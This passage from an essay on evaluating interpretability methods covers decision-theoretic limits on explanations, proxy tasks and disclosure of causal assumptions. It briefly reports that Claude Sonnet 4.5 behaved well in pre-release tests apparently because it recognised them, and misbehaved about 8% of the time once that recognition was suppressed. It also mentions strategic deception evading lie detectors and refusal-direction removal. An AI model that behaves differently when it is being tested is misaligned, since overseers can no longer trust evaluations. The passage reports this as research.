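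In the workflow of Chen, Li and colleagues, researchers and users first define a narrow use case together. They then select candidate methods and evaluate them, first for faithfulness and then for usefulness. Between the two evaluations, Chen, Li and colleagues suggest a simulation in which a program plays the user. In the tennis example, the researchers would train some detectors to rely on the player and others not to, then check whether a simple rule applied to the explanations can tell the two groups of detectors apart. If the rule succeeds but data scientists fail, the problem is probably how people read the explanations.

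Few researchers study users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three major machine learning conferences. The model classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 44% had checked explanations against expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

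### The most an explanation can add

There is also a mathematical limit on how much an explanation can help with a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, derive it by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and draws every correct inference from them. If this person sees a signal v, chooses an action a and receives a payoff u that depends on the true state s, their expected payoff is

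R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Let X be the features of a case, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Z an explanation computed from the two. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Anyone who has X and Ŷ could work out Z, so Z contains no new information. If X includes everything the model sees, even the prediction Ŷ adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker.

Suppose half of all applicants have a certificate, and the application contains no other useful information. Of those with the certificate, 70% would do the job well, compared with 20% of those without it. A recruiter who knows only that 45% of applicants would do well should reject everyone, and will be right 55% of the time. A recruiter who makes the best use of the certificate will be right 75% of the time. An explanation computed from the application can't raise accuracy above 75%, but it could help a recruiter who sometimes overlooks the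 certificate and is right only 60% of the time.

Guo and colleagues therefore measure three values. The theoretical value is how much better the ideal decision-maker does with the information about the case than without it, here 20 percentage points. The complementary value is the part of the possible improvement that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is the effect of showing people the explanation, which takes a randomised experiment to measure.

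The task limits how much ideal use of the information could improve decisions, and switching explanation methods does not raise that limit. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman concludes that researchers should calculate this limit before running a user study. If ideal use of the information would hardly improve decisions, the task is a poor test of any explanation method. She also criticises studies that give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. For example, a recruiter trying to avoid bad hires will look incompetent if researchers count only the good applicants the recruiter rejected.

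Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies and found that the tasks left very different amounts of room for improvement. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did little better on their own than someone who knew only the overall share of fakes. Heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so much of the benefit may have been unrelated to what the maps showed about the model. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Their own judgments already captured most of what the explanations could offer, and no explanation changed their accuracy by more than about 2 points. Guo and colleagues also cite an analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from adding explanations.

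The proof of this limit covers only explanations computed from the case and the prediction. An auditor who wants to know how a model works can still learn something new from a causal test, because two models can give a CV the same score for different reasons and a test may distinguish them.

One of Guo and colleagues' demonstrations is of this kind. The task was to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, using sparse autoencoder features from inside the model. Three features contained nearly all the useful information. But when a language model stood in for the human auditors, its accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five, so it was not making full use of them.

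### Proxy tasks or identifiable claims

If the aim is practical, one could judge an interpretability method more by its results than by what it proves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) argues for something close to this. It recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first and measure progress on a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models that tracks the real goal.

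Their best argument is their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's activations, but they could not say how much a smaller reconstruction error mattered. They learned more from practical tasks, where they had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better. This turned out to be mostly false, so they gave the work a lower priority.

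They contrast this with a success at Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had found the direction with a single pair of prompts and understood little else about the model's internals.

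A commenter on the post objected that demanding a plan for impact discourages the open-ended curiosity behind important discoveries. This objection is about which research to do and doesn't address how to test an explanation.

Joshi and colleagues raise an objection that does concern testing, which is that many internal explanations can account for success on a proxy task, and some of them imply failure on the real goal. Success therefore justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out those explanations, which is a requirement of identifiability. They cite the same disappointing classifiers as Google DeepMind, and argue that the training data had not determined which features would carry over to new data. The DeepMind team likewise warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and miss strategic deception.

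The failed classifiers give each side only partial support. The DeepMind team discovered the failure by running a task, but had predicted the opposite result. Joshi and colleagues can explain the failure, but only afterwards. For a model that already exists, testing it in the conditions where people will use it is more dependable. Nobody can test future models or every possible input this way. For those, a causal claim that has survived serious attempts to refute it is a better basis for prediction than a high score.

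The two approaches also overlap. The 8% figure for Claude may mean that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, or that pushing its activations in any direction makes it behave worse. Google DeepMind says that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. One way to check for them is to push equally hard in unrelated directions, which is a causal control. Google DeepMind also accepts predictions about interventions as proxy tasks. For example, if a single direction inside a model controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

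### Disclosing the assumptions

A reader of a published explanation usually can't rerun the experiments, and so needs to know what the researchers took for granted. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule modelled on economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions behind it. A paper on the internal workings of models would have to:

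1. say in the abstract whether it claims a cause or an association;
2. name the strategy that identifies the cause;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain what would happen to the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, but a large patching effect cannot rule out that it did. Lin and Liu criticize researchers more generally for reporting a good score where they should state and defend an assumption.

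The evidence that this is common is thin. In the main audit, one person coded ten deliberately chosen papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them, and eight relied at least partly on a score in place of a stated assumption. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they could not have found a section in the main text, and the second audit adds almost nothing on this point. The coders also disagreed often about the abstracts. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how the disagreements were settled.

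A paper can also report a test without having a separate section for it. The audit records no attempt at falsification for the GPT-2 circuit paper, but Wang's team looked for evidence that the circuit was incomplete and reported what they found.

Lin and Liu respond to the objection that such sections could turn into boilerplate by saying that reviewers should be told to look for substance. The fourth requirement is the best protection against boilerplate, because authors must name a result that could prove them wrong. The engineer with the job-screening model, for instance, would have to write "no other component detects career gaps" and then look for a CV that still loses points after the repair.
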